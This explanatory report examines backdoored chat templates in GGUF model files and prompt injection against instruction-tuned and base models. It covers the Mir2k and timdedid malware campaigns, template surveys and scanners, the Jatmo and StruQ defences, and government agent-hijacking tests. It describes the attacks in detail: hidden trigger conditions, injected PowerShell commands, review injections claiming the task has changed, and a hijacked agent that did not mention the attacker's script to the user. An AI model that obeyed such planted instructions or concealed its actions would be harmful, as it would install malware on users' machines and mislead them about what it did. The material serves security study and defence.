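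Sorting product reviews into six categories gave weaker results. A score of 16.7% would mean no effect, and Mistral-Small scored 16.6% and Llama-3.1-70B 35.6%.

Three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, chose the attacker's category in 91% to 100% of cases. The researchers couldn't alter these models' templates, so they put the sentence in the system prompt instead. The results show how the models respond to the sentence, but they aren't evidence that an outsider could alter a commercial service's template.

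Because BadTemplate's sentence is always present, it can interfere with normal use. Even without the trigger, Mistral-Small's accuracy at spotting spam fell from 77% to 52%, although most other results changed little. Anyone who recorded the model's full input would also see the sentence in every conversation, whereas in Fogel and colleagues' version the hidden instruction would appear only after a user typed the trigger.

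Both attacks put their instruction in the system block. Wang and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-70B, the instruction worked better there than in the user's message on all five sets of texts. They suggest that models give the system block higher priority.

### Why the model has to follow instructions

The attack relies on instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, especially those in the system block. A base model might treat "Answer in rhyme" as a line from a school worksheet and continue with more exercises. It also usually runs without a chat template, so an instruction hidden there may never reach it.

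Attacks that run code through the template don't have this limit. In llama-cpp-python, the template ran before the model received any input, so the attack didn't depend on what the model had learned.

Some of Fogel and colleagues' results fit the idea that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit. Larger models generally follow instructions better, and within the Llama family, triggered accuracy fell from 19% for the smallest model to 0.2% for the largest. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma families show the same pattern. But Qwen3-4B still answered 68% of the questions correctly during the attack, and Mistral-8B resisted it better than Mistral-7B did.

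Fogel and colleagues also found that models with high scores on SORRY-Bench tended to produce the attacker's links more often. They use this score to measure how well a model follows instructions, but SORRY-Bench was designed to test whether models refuse unsafe requests, so it is a rough substitute at best. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that better instruction following makes the attack succeed more often. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version.

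Defenders can also make use of models' tendency to follow instructions in templates. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that mark the user's message as untrusted, and combined them with a system prompt about safety. Across seven models, this combination raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by about 12 percentage points on average, and the models refused almost no harmless questions. The defense protects against users who try to misuse a model, but not against an attacker who has altered the template.

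### Two surveys of public templates

These experiments don't show how many harmful templates are in circulation. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes surveying about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face for the data-analysis company Splunk. The survey dates from January 2026, before the malicious GGUF models of that November. His program read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to get the template. After removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, he had roughly 50 templates to inspect.

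Hodgkinson looked for templates that differed from the one visible in the repository, especially ones that added undisclosed instructions. The differences he found were matters of style or structure, or came from people adapting a model to another program. He concluded that template poisoning was "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

That conclusion is less certain than it appears from the number of files. Fogel counted about 2,600 distinct templates on Hugging Face in the same month. Hodgkinson probably grouped similar templates, so he may not have inspected every distinct one and could have missed a few lines added to one of them. His definition also excludes attackers who display the harmful template openly and rely on nobody reading it.

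By contrast, *Canary*, a 2026 audit of 185,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, flagged 24 of the more than 130,000 templates it examined, or roughly one in 5,400. Its program searches each template's structure for set patterns without running the template. These patterns include code that tries to reach the operating system, invisible characters, and instructions that appear only if the user's message contains certain text.

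Twenty of these contained code, including reverse shells, that would run on an engine without Jinja's restricted mode. Some may be demonstrations, since Peng uploaded one to Hugging Face when he reported the llama-cpp-python flaw. The other four could change what the model wrote without running any code. The clearest example added a link to the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions. That repository had "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment.

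*Canary*'s developers assessed the 24 templates themselves and claim that all are malicious, with no false positives, but they also describe the program's findings as "review prompts, not verdicts". Their assessment doesn't show how many harmful templates the program missed or whether anyone ran the ones it found.

One survey found that harmful templates were rare, and the other found none. The difference could come from the surveys' definitions, methods or file collection dates.

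### Who checks the template

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a weakness in how Hugging Face displayed chat templates. A repository often holds several GGUF files, one for each level of quantisation, and the site showed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the version that most people download. A user could then check the template on the page and still run the altered one.

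Pillar reported this to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the issue was how the site displays templates and not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would take the problem into account in future designs. Pillar also contacted the developers of LM Studio, a program for finding and running local models, who replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

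LM Studio's reply would be more reasonable if users could easily see what they were supposed to review. At the time, its model search didn't show templates, and the program loaded whatever template came with the file.

Hugging Face's scanners also showed no warnings when Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models, which they later removed. The researchers published a screenshot of one, a Phi-4 model, with its scans complete and no problems reported. The scanners check for known malware, unsafe pickle code and dangerous file structures. An altered template contains none of these because it is ordinary text that uses permitted functions.

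### Comparing a template with the original

A user can find a hidden instruction by reading the template, which isn't possible with a backdoor in the weights. A template is one or more pages of text, and any added condition has to appear in it.

The simplest check is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the model's maker published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this and highlights any added or removed lines. Quantising a model changes its weights but not its template, so an untampered copy can match exactly. The user has to check the file they plan to run and get the original from the maker's own account.

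A mismatch doesn't prove that a template is harmful. Organisations change templates to add their own instructions, and people who convert models change templates to fix errors or make tool calls work. An attacker can make a malicious change look like one of these. Fogel demonstrated the attack on Phi-4-mini because that model needs a custom template to call functions, so users already expect its template to look unusual. A user who finds a difference has to read the added lines and decide whether they belong there.

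Formatting code often checks who wrote a message but seldom needs to check it for a particular phrase. Fogel and colleagues therefore suggest that hubs scan for templates that go through the messages, look for specific text from the user, and then add instructions to the system block. Such a scanner would have caught the altered models in their tests. An attacker could evade it by encoding the trigger or splitting the condition into several parts, though a person reading the template might well find such code suspicious.

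Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could detect malicious chat templates, and it missed most of them. They showed it 40 templates containing a BadTemplate instruction, five times each, and it identified the template as malicious in only 15 of the 200 checks. It never flagged 35 of the 40, and it raised no false alarms about clean templates. The instructions only specified how to sort a text, so they may have looked like part of a normal task. GPT-4o is also old by 2026 standards, so a newer model might do better.

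Users can also avoid the file's template. llama.cpp's server accepts a template from a separate file, as Fogel and colleagues' browser test shows, so a user can download the maker's official template and use it with a stranger's quantised copy. This avoids any instructions hidden in the copy's template but does not affect a backdoor in the weights.

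## The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

In January 2026 Hodgkinson described template poisoning as a risk that had not yet been exploited. On 26 November the security researcher Düzgün, who publishes through a project called Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five with malicious chat templates in their GGUF files. Two of them, from the account Mir2k, also had a Windows trojan at the end of the file. The other three, from the account timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands.

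Nearly everything known about the files comes from Düzgün's report. Press accounts mostly repeat it, though two journalists also checked the repositories.

### A program after the last weights

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table that give the position and size of every tensor. The inference engine reads only the header, the table and the tensors. If the last tensor ends at byte 10,000 of a 12,000-byte file, the engine never reads the last 2,000 bytes and gives no warning about them. An attacker can put anything there without changing how the model loads or answers.

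Safetensors doesn't allow this, because its loader rejects any file that the tensors don't fill exactly. Models in that format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, and an attacker could still alter those.

Mir2k's hidden program was 11.47 megabytes. One of the two uploads had almost the same name as a popular Qwen3.5 model that is 6.6 gigabytes in Ollama's model library. The program would make a file of that size less than 0.2% larger, which few people would notice.

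In one upload, Mir2k left the program in its ordinary form but added about half a megabyte of filler after it, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, removing the patterns that scanners recognise. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert. File size may be part of the reason. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and many language models are larger.

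Düzgün traces the idea of hiding malware in a model to EvilModel, a 2021 project that wrote malicious code into the least significant digits of the weights. He found no earlier report of an attacker combining an appended program with a template that the attacker changed days later.

The trojan, called ollie, steals saved passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave, but it can't read those Chrome protects with a newer kind of encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes, and Windows crashes if the user ends its process. The trojan tries to get administrator rights without asking the user, but ThreatRoundup describes this feature as broken.

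### Two template changes in one day

Mir2k first uploaded both models with clean templates. A user who compared the template with the original on 24 November would have found nothing wrong, even though the trojan was already in the file.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k replaced both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a system message in French that told the model to start every answer with a particular line of PowerShell, a command language built into Windows. When someone runs that line, it finds the model file on the disk, extracts the trojan from the end of that file and starts it.

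Someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet would therefore get a line of PowerShell followed by a normal answer. Many people would ignore the line, but someone who had asked how to fix a Windows problem might think it was the solution. Other attackers use the same trick without a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign from the same week in which attackers used web pages to get visitors to paste a command that supposedly installed a game cheat but actually installed an infostealer.

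Mir2k was apparently still working on the attack. The first version of the command looked for the model only in the Downloads folder. The second searched the user's whole profile and picked the largest GGUF file, so it would probably fail for anyone who kept a bigger model in their profile.

### Three copies of one small model

The timdedid repositories advertised uncensored models for cybersecurity work. One had "qwen3.8" in its name, but according to ThreatRoundup all three contained the same file, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights.

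These files contained no trojan. Their template added a fake system instruction if the user's latest message included a certain everyday phrase, directing an agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. Many ordinary questions contain the phrase, so most users would eventually set off the attack without noticing. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it would have done.

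It is also uncertain how often the model would have followed the instruction. In the tests by Fogel and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, carried out the attacker's task in fewer than a fifth of runs on one set of agent tasks. A smaller model might overlook the hidden instruction more often or garble the tool call.

### What has to happen before the malware runs

Loading or chatting with one of these models doesn't start any malware, even though its chat template is a program that the engine runs for every message. By contrast, the 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python let a malicious template run commands on the computer as soon as the package processed it.

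Düzgün explains that the November templates only added text to the model's input and didn't try to escape the engine's restrictions. Someone or something still had to run the resulting command. Cornelißen and ThreatRoundup give the same account, as does a Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

*免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article by the Hong Kong journalist 黃, states that the attack on agents never needs the user's confirmation. This is true only if the agent harness runs commands without asking, a setting the article advises readers to turn off.

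The two attacks need the following:

| Step | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| The user downloads an unverified model | Either of two models | Any of three identical models, or a copy on Ollama |
| The template adds a hidden instruction | In every conversation, from 26 November | When a message contains a common phrase |
| The malware is available | At the end of the model file | On a website |
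| The model follows the instruction | It prints a command | It writes a tool call |
| Someone or something runs the command | A person pastes it into PowerShell | An agent harness runs it |

Each attack fails if any of its steps fails. Both attacks also need Windows, because the trojan runs on it and the timdedid script was meant for it. Mir2k's command arrives as ordinary text, so a harness that acts only on tool calls would not run it.

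Instruction tuning matters in the fourth step. Mir2k had put a working trojan on the victim's disk but still needed a model that would print a specific line when told to, which a base model is unlikely to do.

### When the harness doesn't ask

A harness can carry out a tool call immediately or ask the user first. The choice matters most for tools that run whatever code the model writes, such as the "python" example in llama.cpp's documentation.

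Suppose someone connects a model with a template like timdedid's to a harness with a tool of this kind, then asks for the capital of Peru in a prompt that includes the trigger. The model writes a tool call that downloads and runs a program. If the harness asks for approval, the user sees a request to download something and has good reason to refuse, because a geography question doesn't require a download. If the harness approves commands automatically, the program may be running before the answer appears.

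With automatic approval, the user's last chance to stop the attack is when they choose the model and connect it to the tool. After that, whether the attack succeeds depends on the model and the software.

Approval is less useful when the agent runs many commands. A programmer who has approved 30 harmless downloads in an afternoon may not read the next one closely. Allowing every future use of a PowerShell tool has much the same effect as automatic approval. The harness should also show the exact command, because the model's description may leave out the harmful part. In the OpenHands test by Fogel and colleagues, the agent didn't mention the attacker's script when it described its work.

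Connecting a stranger's model to an agent takes little effort. Ollama lists a family of abliterated Qwen3.5 models, downloaded 135,700 times, alongside one-line commands that start coding agents such as Codex and OpenCode with the chosen model. Hugging Face's *Ornith-1.0-35B-uncensored* page includes commands that serve a GGUF file through llama.cpp and make it the default model for OpenClaw, another agent. One of those commands contains an option called "accept-risk", which presumably answers a warning in advance. If so, someone who pastes the command may never read the warning.

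Nothing indicates that either of these models is malicious. But the commands work the same way for any model, so someone used to pasting them could connect a malicious one just as quickly.

### Download counts and victims

By 27 November, Mir2k's two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, and timdedid's three had 482 between them, for a total of 2,428. All five were still online when Düzgün published his report that day.

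| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid uploads its three models |
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of which stay empty, and uploads its first model |
| 24 | Mir2k uploads its second model |
| 26 | Mir2k changes both templates twice; Düzgün runs his scan |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes his report; the five models have 2,428 downloads |
| 28 | Faisal reports 2,807 downloads and says Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories |
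| 29 | Cornelißen finds a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama with 173 downloads |

黃 gives the same total of 2,807 but dates it to 29 November, just before the removal. Faisal had reported the figure and the removal a day earlier, so Hugging Face must have acted on 27 or 28 November.

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün writes in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Faisal calls 2,428 an upper bound on the number of affected users, but the number could be higher because downloads continued after that count, the copy on Ollama had its own downloads, and one person may download a model for a whole office.

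The number of infected computers is unknown but probably far below the number of downloads. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction that could start it. Total downloads rose by 379 between the counts of 27 and 28 November, after Mir2k had changed its templates, but that figure covers all five models. Users who got the altered templates were at risk only if they ran the command or gave an agent permission to run it.

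It is also unclear who was responsible. The French system message is weak evidence of the author's language, and ThreatRoundup reports no link between either account and a known group.

The five malicious repositories were about one in 45,000 of the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal says the scan covered. *Canary* flagged 24 templates, most of which tried to run code directly, in a somewhat smaller collection. The two projects may have defined malicious templates differently, or Hugging Face may have removed some of the files before Düzgün's scan. A single-day scan also misses anything already taken down, such as the fake Llama model that ARTEX uploaded on 24 November.

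All five repositories advertised uncensored or abliterated models. The site had over 6,500 such models in July, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### The same name, a different file

A repository's owner can change its files without changing its name. One member of a team could have downloaded a Mir2k model on 24 November, read its template and told a colleague that it looked safe. If the colleague had downloaded the model from the same page two days later, they could have received a different template that printed the PowerShell command.

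A GGUF file includes its template, so changing the template changes the file's hash. Cornelißen therefore recommends recording both the hash and the revision of a model, then giving everyone on the team that exact file. Pinning the revision from 24 November would have kept the team from receiving the altered template, but it would not have removed the trojan, which was there from the first upload. 黃's article wrongly describes the early files as completely clean.

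Honest publishers also update their templates, for example to prevent the server errors mentioned on FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B abliterated* page. Anyone who wants such a fix therefore has to read the new template before switching to it.

Removing a repository from one site leaves other copies in place. Cornelißen found that the model file on Ollama had the same hash as the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. Copies also remain on the computers of people who downloaded the models, and an organisation may have more on its internal servers.

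### What gguf-radar can check

Düzgün released a free program called gguf-radar that looks for appended data and suspicious templates without running the model. It can check files on a user's computer or in a Hugging Face repository. According to 黃, it can check a repository without downloading the whole model because it can read just the parts it needs.

Finding appended data is mostly a matter of calculating from the header and table where the last tensor ends. Anything beyond that point is worth inspecting. Judging a template is harder because the program has to distinguish a malicious instruction from a legitimate one. Automatic checks can easily fail at this, as Wang and colleagues showed when GPT-4o missed most of their altered templates.

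gguf-radar can also write a cleaned copy of a file. Düzgün designed this to clear four hiding places, including the two that the November attackers used and two that he reproduced only in the lab. Because the copy keeps the original weights, any backdoor in them remains. The copy also has a different hash, so a team that uses it needs to record the new one.

The program was two days old when Cornelißen wrote about it, and he hadn't tested it. He advised readers to look through its code before running it, and preferably to run it in isolation.

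## Do instruction-tuned models obey attackers more readily than base models?

Even a genuine model with a clean template is vulnerable to prompt injection, because an attacker can harm the user just by putting instructions into a web page, e-mail or document that the model will read. Instruction tuning should make these attacks easier, since it teaches a model to follow instructions. The few relevant experiments have conflicting results, partly because they test different things.

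### One hostile review

*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on an online shop that uses a model to summarise ten customer reviews of a product. A competitor could take over the summary by posting a single review. The review contains a fake summary, which makes the job look finished, followed by a claim that the model's task has changed and an instruction to report that all ten reviews are negative.

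An instruction-tuned model cannot reliably distinguish the shop's instruction from the competitor's. The competitor's instruction comes later and is worded to replace the shop's, so the model may well follow it.

A base model produces a likely continuation of the same text. That could be a summary, but it could also be an eleventh review or a complaint about the strange review. The model might print the competitor's verdict if that were likely to come next, and it might never write the summary the shop wanted.

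A fair comparison is difficult because a base model that ignores all instructions would get a perfect score on a test that measures only obedience to the attacker. Researchers first have to get the base model to perform the intended task.

### Jatmo

In December 2023, Piet and colleagues trained base models to do one job each. For the job of summarising reviews, they collected sets of reviews and had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, write a summary of each set. They then fine-tuned davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, on about 400 pairs of reviews and summaries, leaving out the instruction to summarise.

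An ordinary application gives its model an instruction along with the reviews, and relies on the model to ignore any instructions in the reviews. A Jatmo model receives only the reviews. It is trained to summarize them, so it needs no instruction, and it has had no general training in following instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which writes the training examples, is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, but it is given only harmless reviews.

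The researchers built a model for each of seven tasks and tried 13 attacks on each model. Ten attacks came from a public collection of prompt injections, and three were written for the model's task. Every attack was an instruction to ignore the task and print one specific word. The researchers put each attack at the start, at the end and at a random point in the middle of the test inputs. The table gives the success rate of the best attack.

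| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo: start / middle / end | Jatmo model: highest at any position | Jatmo's quality against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising code | 98% / 12% / 96% | 0% | 2% lower |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 100% / 89% / 99% | 0% | 2% lower |
| Summarising product reviews | 98% / 93% / 100% | 2% | Same |
| Translating English into French | 100% / 52% / 100% | 0% | 1% lower |
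| Summarising news | 99% / 71% / 100% | 1% | Same |
| Detecting toxic comments | 89% / 84% / 85% | 0% | Same |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 99% / not tested / 100% | 0% | 1% lower |

On average, the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The researchers reported that only two of 23,400 attacked inputs worked on a Jatmo model.

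They counted an attack as successful only if the model printed the word and nothing else, which could hide partial successes. When they read the 3,900 outputs for the news task, they found four. In two of these the model printed the word and then continued with the task, and in the other two it wrote nonsense that contained the word.

A model protected by Jatmo can do only one task, so an application that uses 20 different instructions needs 20 models, each with its own training data. The data is fairly easy to produce. GPT-4 generated 800 more inputs from one real example, and the resulting models still reached 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality. The method suits a repeated task, such as summarising a shop's reviews, but it can't work for a local model that answers questions or operates a computer, because people write a new request every time.

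Jatmo also doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. GPT-3.5-Turbo is not a tuned version of davinci-002. Only the davinci-002 models were trained for the specific task, and only GPT-3.5-Turbo received a written instruction mixed in with the data. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. The choice of attacks also favoured the davinci-002 models, because the researchers picked the ten attacks from the public collection for their success against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

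Piet and colleagues expected that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model for one task wouldn't protect it, since it could still do many other things on request. They didn't test this.

### A retest in 2025

Suri and McCrae (2025) ran something close to the missing test in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and three base models from Meta and Alibaba on the same 1,500 examples to summarise reviews of beauty products.

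The attacks were also stronger. Suri and McCrae adapted HouYi, a program that combines and varies injections over several rounds and keeps the ones that work best. They used 72 attacks to make each model end its summary with a certain word and another 72 to make it give the current date.

GPT-3.5-Turbo followed every attack, even though it had been fine-tuned for a single task. As Piet and colleagues had predicted, such training was not enough to protect an instruction-tuned model. Attacks on the base models had average success rates of 9.7% for Qwen1.5-0.5B (the smallest), 11.1% for LLaMA-2 7B and 25% for Qwen1.5-4B. But GPT-3.5-Turbo is also much larger and comes from a different company, so this still isn't a comparison of one model before and after instruction tuning.

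The base models did far worse than in the original Jatmo experiment. The scoring could explain some of the difference, because the date test counted any date-like text as a successful attack, and a summary that ignored the attack might still contain a date. But most of the successful attacks were on the added-word test.

Suri and McCrae found that their base models sometimes obeyed words such as "append", "ignore" and "rewrite", although Piet and colleagues had assumed that a base model "cannot understand instructions". Suri and McCrae suggest that the models learned this in the first stage of training, from tutorials and programming forums. On such pages an instruction often comes just before its result, so predicting the next word can amount to following the instruction. Mentions of programming languages also made the models abandon the summary and write unrelated code.

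Suri and McCrae also report that the models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. The three base models fit that pattern, but that is a small sample. GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality score is hard to compare with the base models' scores because it measures overlap with reference summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote.

### The same model before and after tuning

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, October 2026), which tested ten models with between 3 billion and 13 billion weights on programming tasks. The ten included three pairs, each made up of a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

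The researchers wrote 700 small, unfinished web programs. Each contained a comment (a note programmers leave in code) describing an insecure function to add. One comment described code that runs any operating-system command a visitor to the website names. Such a comment could reach a coding assistant through a copied snippet or a shared project. The researchers asked each model to complete the parts of the programs marked by these comments, then used automatic detectors to check the results for security flaws.

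| Model | Insecure programs from the base version | Insecure programs from the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion weights | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Micro, 3 billion weights | 92.3% | 84.1% |

In every pair, the tuned version wrote insecure code less often than the base version, by 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all ten models, the average rate was 86.5% for base models and 84.5% for tuned ones. That two-point difference is uncertain because there are so few models. The 90% confidence interval runs from a rate 5.5 points higher for tuned models to one 9.5 points lower, which rules out a gap of ten points but not one of five.

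Munir and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning isn't necessary for this behaviour, and their data supports that. Tuning could still affect prompt injection in general. In the shop example, the competitor's instruction conflicts with the shop's, so the model has to abandon one to follow the other. Here the user asked the model to complete whatever the comments described, so the planted comment was the task itself. A model could resist only by disregarding the user's request or by writing a safer version of what was requested.

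Code is also a special case for base models because public code is full of comments followed by lines that do what the comment describes. A base model continuing a file will therefore tend to carry out the comments in it, but it has much less of a pattern to follow when summarizing customer reviews.

For comparison, Munir and colleagues gave the models 700 ordinary programming tasks, and only 1.7% to 5.1% of the resulting programs had a comparable flaw. They acknowledge that this contrast exaggerates the effect of the malicious comments, because most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity to write insecure code. The comparison between base and tuned versions doesn't have this problem, because both worked on the same programs.

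An experiment on misinformation points the other way. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compared how readily base and tuned versions of four open-weight models accepted false claims. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning was directly responsible for the tuned models' high susceptibility to falsehoods in the user's part of the conversation. A false claim isn't a command, so this doesn't measure prompt injection. But it does suggest that tuning changes how much weight a model gives to text depending on where the text appears, and a document pasted into a chat usually appears in the user's part.

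### Teaching a model to refuse, or to rank instructions

Besides teaching a model to follow instructions, developers can use instruction tuning to teach it to refuse harmful requests and to give some instructions priority over others. A base model has had none of this training, so a carefully tuned model could in principle resist an attacker better than its base version.

Refusal helps only when the injected request looks harmful. A model might refuse to steal a password because a web page told it to, but a request to report that ten reviews are negative looks ordinary. The form of the request also matters. In a single example that was not part of their measurements, Munir and colleagues show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that would let users of a program grant themselves administrator rights, but wrote the code when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished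 program.

Training a model to rank instructions addresses the problem more directly. *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) explains two methods. StruQ puts the trusted instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow instructions only in the first. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores an injected instruction over one that obeys it. With either method, a model should learn to treat the competitor's text as another review rather than an instruction. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" similarly trains models to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources.

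These methods don't require a company's resources. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Resist Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, from the security vendor WithSecure, describes further training Meta's Llama3-8B in this way on a limited set of examples.

Another defence works without changing the model's weights. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, from Microsoft, describes altering outside text consistently throughout so that the model can distinguish it from the rest of the prompt. With OpenAI's GPT models, this cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. The application can instruct the model to treat the altered text only as data, but the model has to follow that instruction, so the defence relies on the same instruction tuning that the attack exploits.

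A modified model may no longer have the resistance to attackers that its original developer trained into it. Abliteration, which removes refusals, might also damage the model's ability to prioritize some instructions over others, and further fine-tuning could accidentally weaken that ability.

### Government tests of models as agents

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests whether prompt injections can take over models that use tools, an attack it calls agent hijacking. Its tests show how much this vulnerability varies among instruction-tuned models from different makers, but they don't include base models.

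In September 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the leading US models tested. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

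The announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates. It also quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so its publisher had a political interest in the result. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate models with public weights from the rest, because the four US models CAISI evaluated included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download.

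By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the attacks tested hijacked this newer Chinese model. The agency downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers as an agent in a simulated office, with malicious instructions hidden in e-mails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of hiding place and malicious task, CAISI selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks.

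CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other models with public weights but fewer than the closed US models. This test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. The closed models ran with their makers' additional safeguards, so the test compared a bare model with models protected by extra software. The bare model is the relevant one for someone choosing a model to run at home, but CAISI did not test abliterated versions, and the copy it ran needed data-centre hardware.

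Testing only with known attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people could devise their own attacks, and reports over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model fell to at least one attack. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but seldom the other way round.

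In late 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan, which had hosted the competition, published a tracker with an even wider range. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Models with public weights, such as Nvidia's, generally did worse. A likely explanation is that makers train and test their models differently, since publishing the weights doesn't in itself change how a model responds to an injection.

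Resistance can also depend on who appears to be giving the instruction. In a test of 18 models as agents, direct prompt injection got 17 to install and run malware, and text planted in documents the agent searched worked on 15. All 18 complied when the request came from another agent, including those that had resisted the same instruction in other forms. A model that has learned to distrust documents may still treat another agent's instructions as legitimate.

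### One small test of gpt-oss-20b

*The security paradox of local LLMs* (Migdal, 2025), an article for the software company Quesma, argues that local models are much easier to trick than the leading commercial ones. Migdal asked gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two models with public weights, to write a web server with a hidden way to run code on it, which the prompt described as a harmless surprise feature. The model included the feature in 95% of 100 attempts with the most effective version of the prompt and in 86% of 800 attempts with other versions.

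In a second test, he distracted the model with a series of quick questions, then asked for a program that would fetch and run code from a website. This worked 43.5% of the time, and the resulting program would attack the programmer's computer as soon as someone ran it.

These numbers describe one small instruction-tuned model. Migdal ran only a few spot checks on GPT-5, which appeared to resist the first prompt and sometimes complied with the second. He didn't test a base model or a range of local models. The prompts he printed put the malicious request in the main instruction, without a conflicting request from an honest user. Like the experiment by Munir and colleagues, his test shows that a model will write dangerous code when asked in the right way. It is weaker evidence of whether the model would abandon a user's task because of something in a document.

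### Attacking a base model with examples

An attacker can steer a base model with examples instead of orders, which is how people commonly get base models to do a job. To summarise reviews, a user might write three sets of reviews, each followed by the heading "Summary" and a suitable paragraph, then add a new set and the heading. The model continues the pattern by writing a summary of the new set.

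An attacker who can guess the layout can write a review that contains several fake examples, each with a summary that calls the product terrible. A base model that picks up this pattern may summarize the real reviews the same way, even though nobody instructed it to.

This is probably harder than attacking an instruction-tuned model, because the attacker has to predict how the user has arranged the text. But the low success rates for base models in the Jatmo experiments don't show how hard it is, because all of those attacks relied on a command, even the ones that included a fake summary. An attack designed for base models might have done better.

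Connecting a base model to an agent harness creates a further risk, because the harness acts on the model's output regardless of why the model produced it. When an injection made Suri and McCrae's base models write code instead of a summary, the result was only a bad summary, but a harness that ran every block of code in the output would have run that code. Most base models rarely produce a well-formed tool call, so many attacks would fail, but unreliable output is a poor security measure. Chromium's guidelines, which make no exception for base models, state that "models cannot be used to sanitize data".

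### The missing comparison

In tests, base models trained for one narrow task were much less vulnerable to attack than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which stayed fully vulnerable even after the same training. Instruction tuning plausibly explains the difference, because the attacks were written commands and tuning trains a model to follow written commands. This has not been shown, however, since the models also differed in size and maker. When researchers compared matched versions of the same models on code completion, the base versions were slightly more vulnerable.

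A better experiment would fine-tune the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model to summarise the same reviews, then attack both with commands and with false examples. It would still cover only models trained for a narrow task. Most people who run a model locally want it to handle whatever they ask. To do that, a base model would need some other way to learn what its user wants, such as examples in its input, and an attacker could supply examples too.

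## Backdoors trained into the weights

An attacker who controls a model's weights can train or edit the model to respond to something ordinary, such as a company name or a date, with insecure code or a harmful command. The attacker then doesn't need to put instructions in the model's input. An altered chat template can have the same effect, but it is much easier to inspect than the weights.

### How training hides a condition

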